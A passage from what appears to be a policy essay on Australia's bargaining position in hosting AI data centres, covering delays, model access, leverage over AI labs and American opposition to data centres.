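By this standard, Queensland's pause at Western Downs is a considered delay. Australia's failure to ask for model access is harder to classify. The government had little reason to expect a cut-off in March, but it had seen one by September, when the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet opened its consultation on AI training and large data centres. Ministers may have decided that cheaper power mattered more than model access, but they could have asked for both.

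Moving too fast can also waste leverage. Merchant urges Australia to act before companies commit to other countries, and it should certainly build grid connections faster. But if it approved sites for free to be first, it would get the worst results in the table. Waiting might even improve its terms if Americans keep turning against data centres. DCD reported that a state senator in Virginia proposed a three-year moratorium in October. *OpenAI announces data centre community compact after political earthquake* (Combs, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised to change how it builds days after the November midterm elections. If the value of the lab's next-best site in the example fell from 4 to 3, the host's gain would rise from 1.75 to 2.25. If OpenAI's promises win over American communities, that site will become more valuable again.
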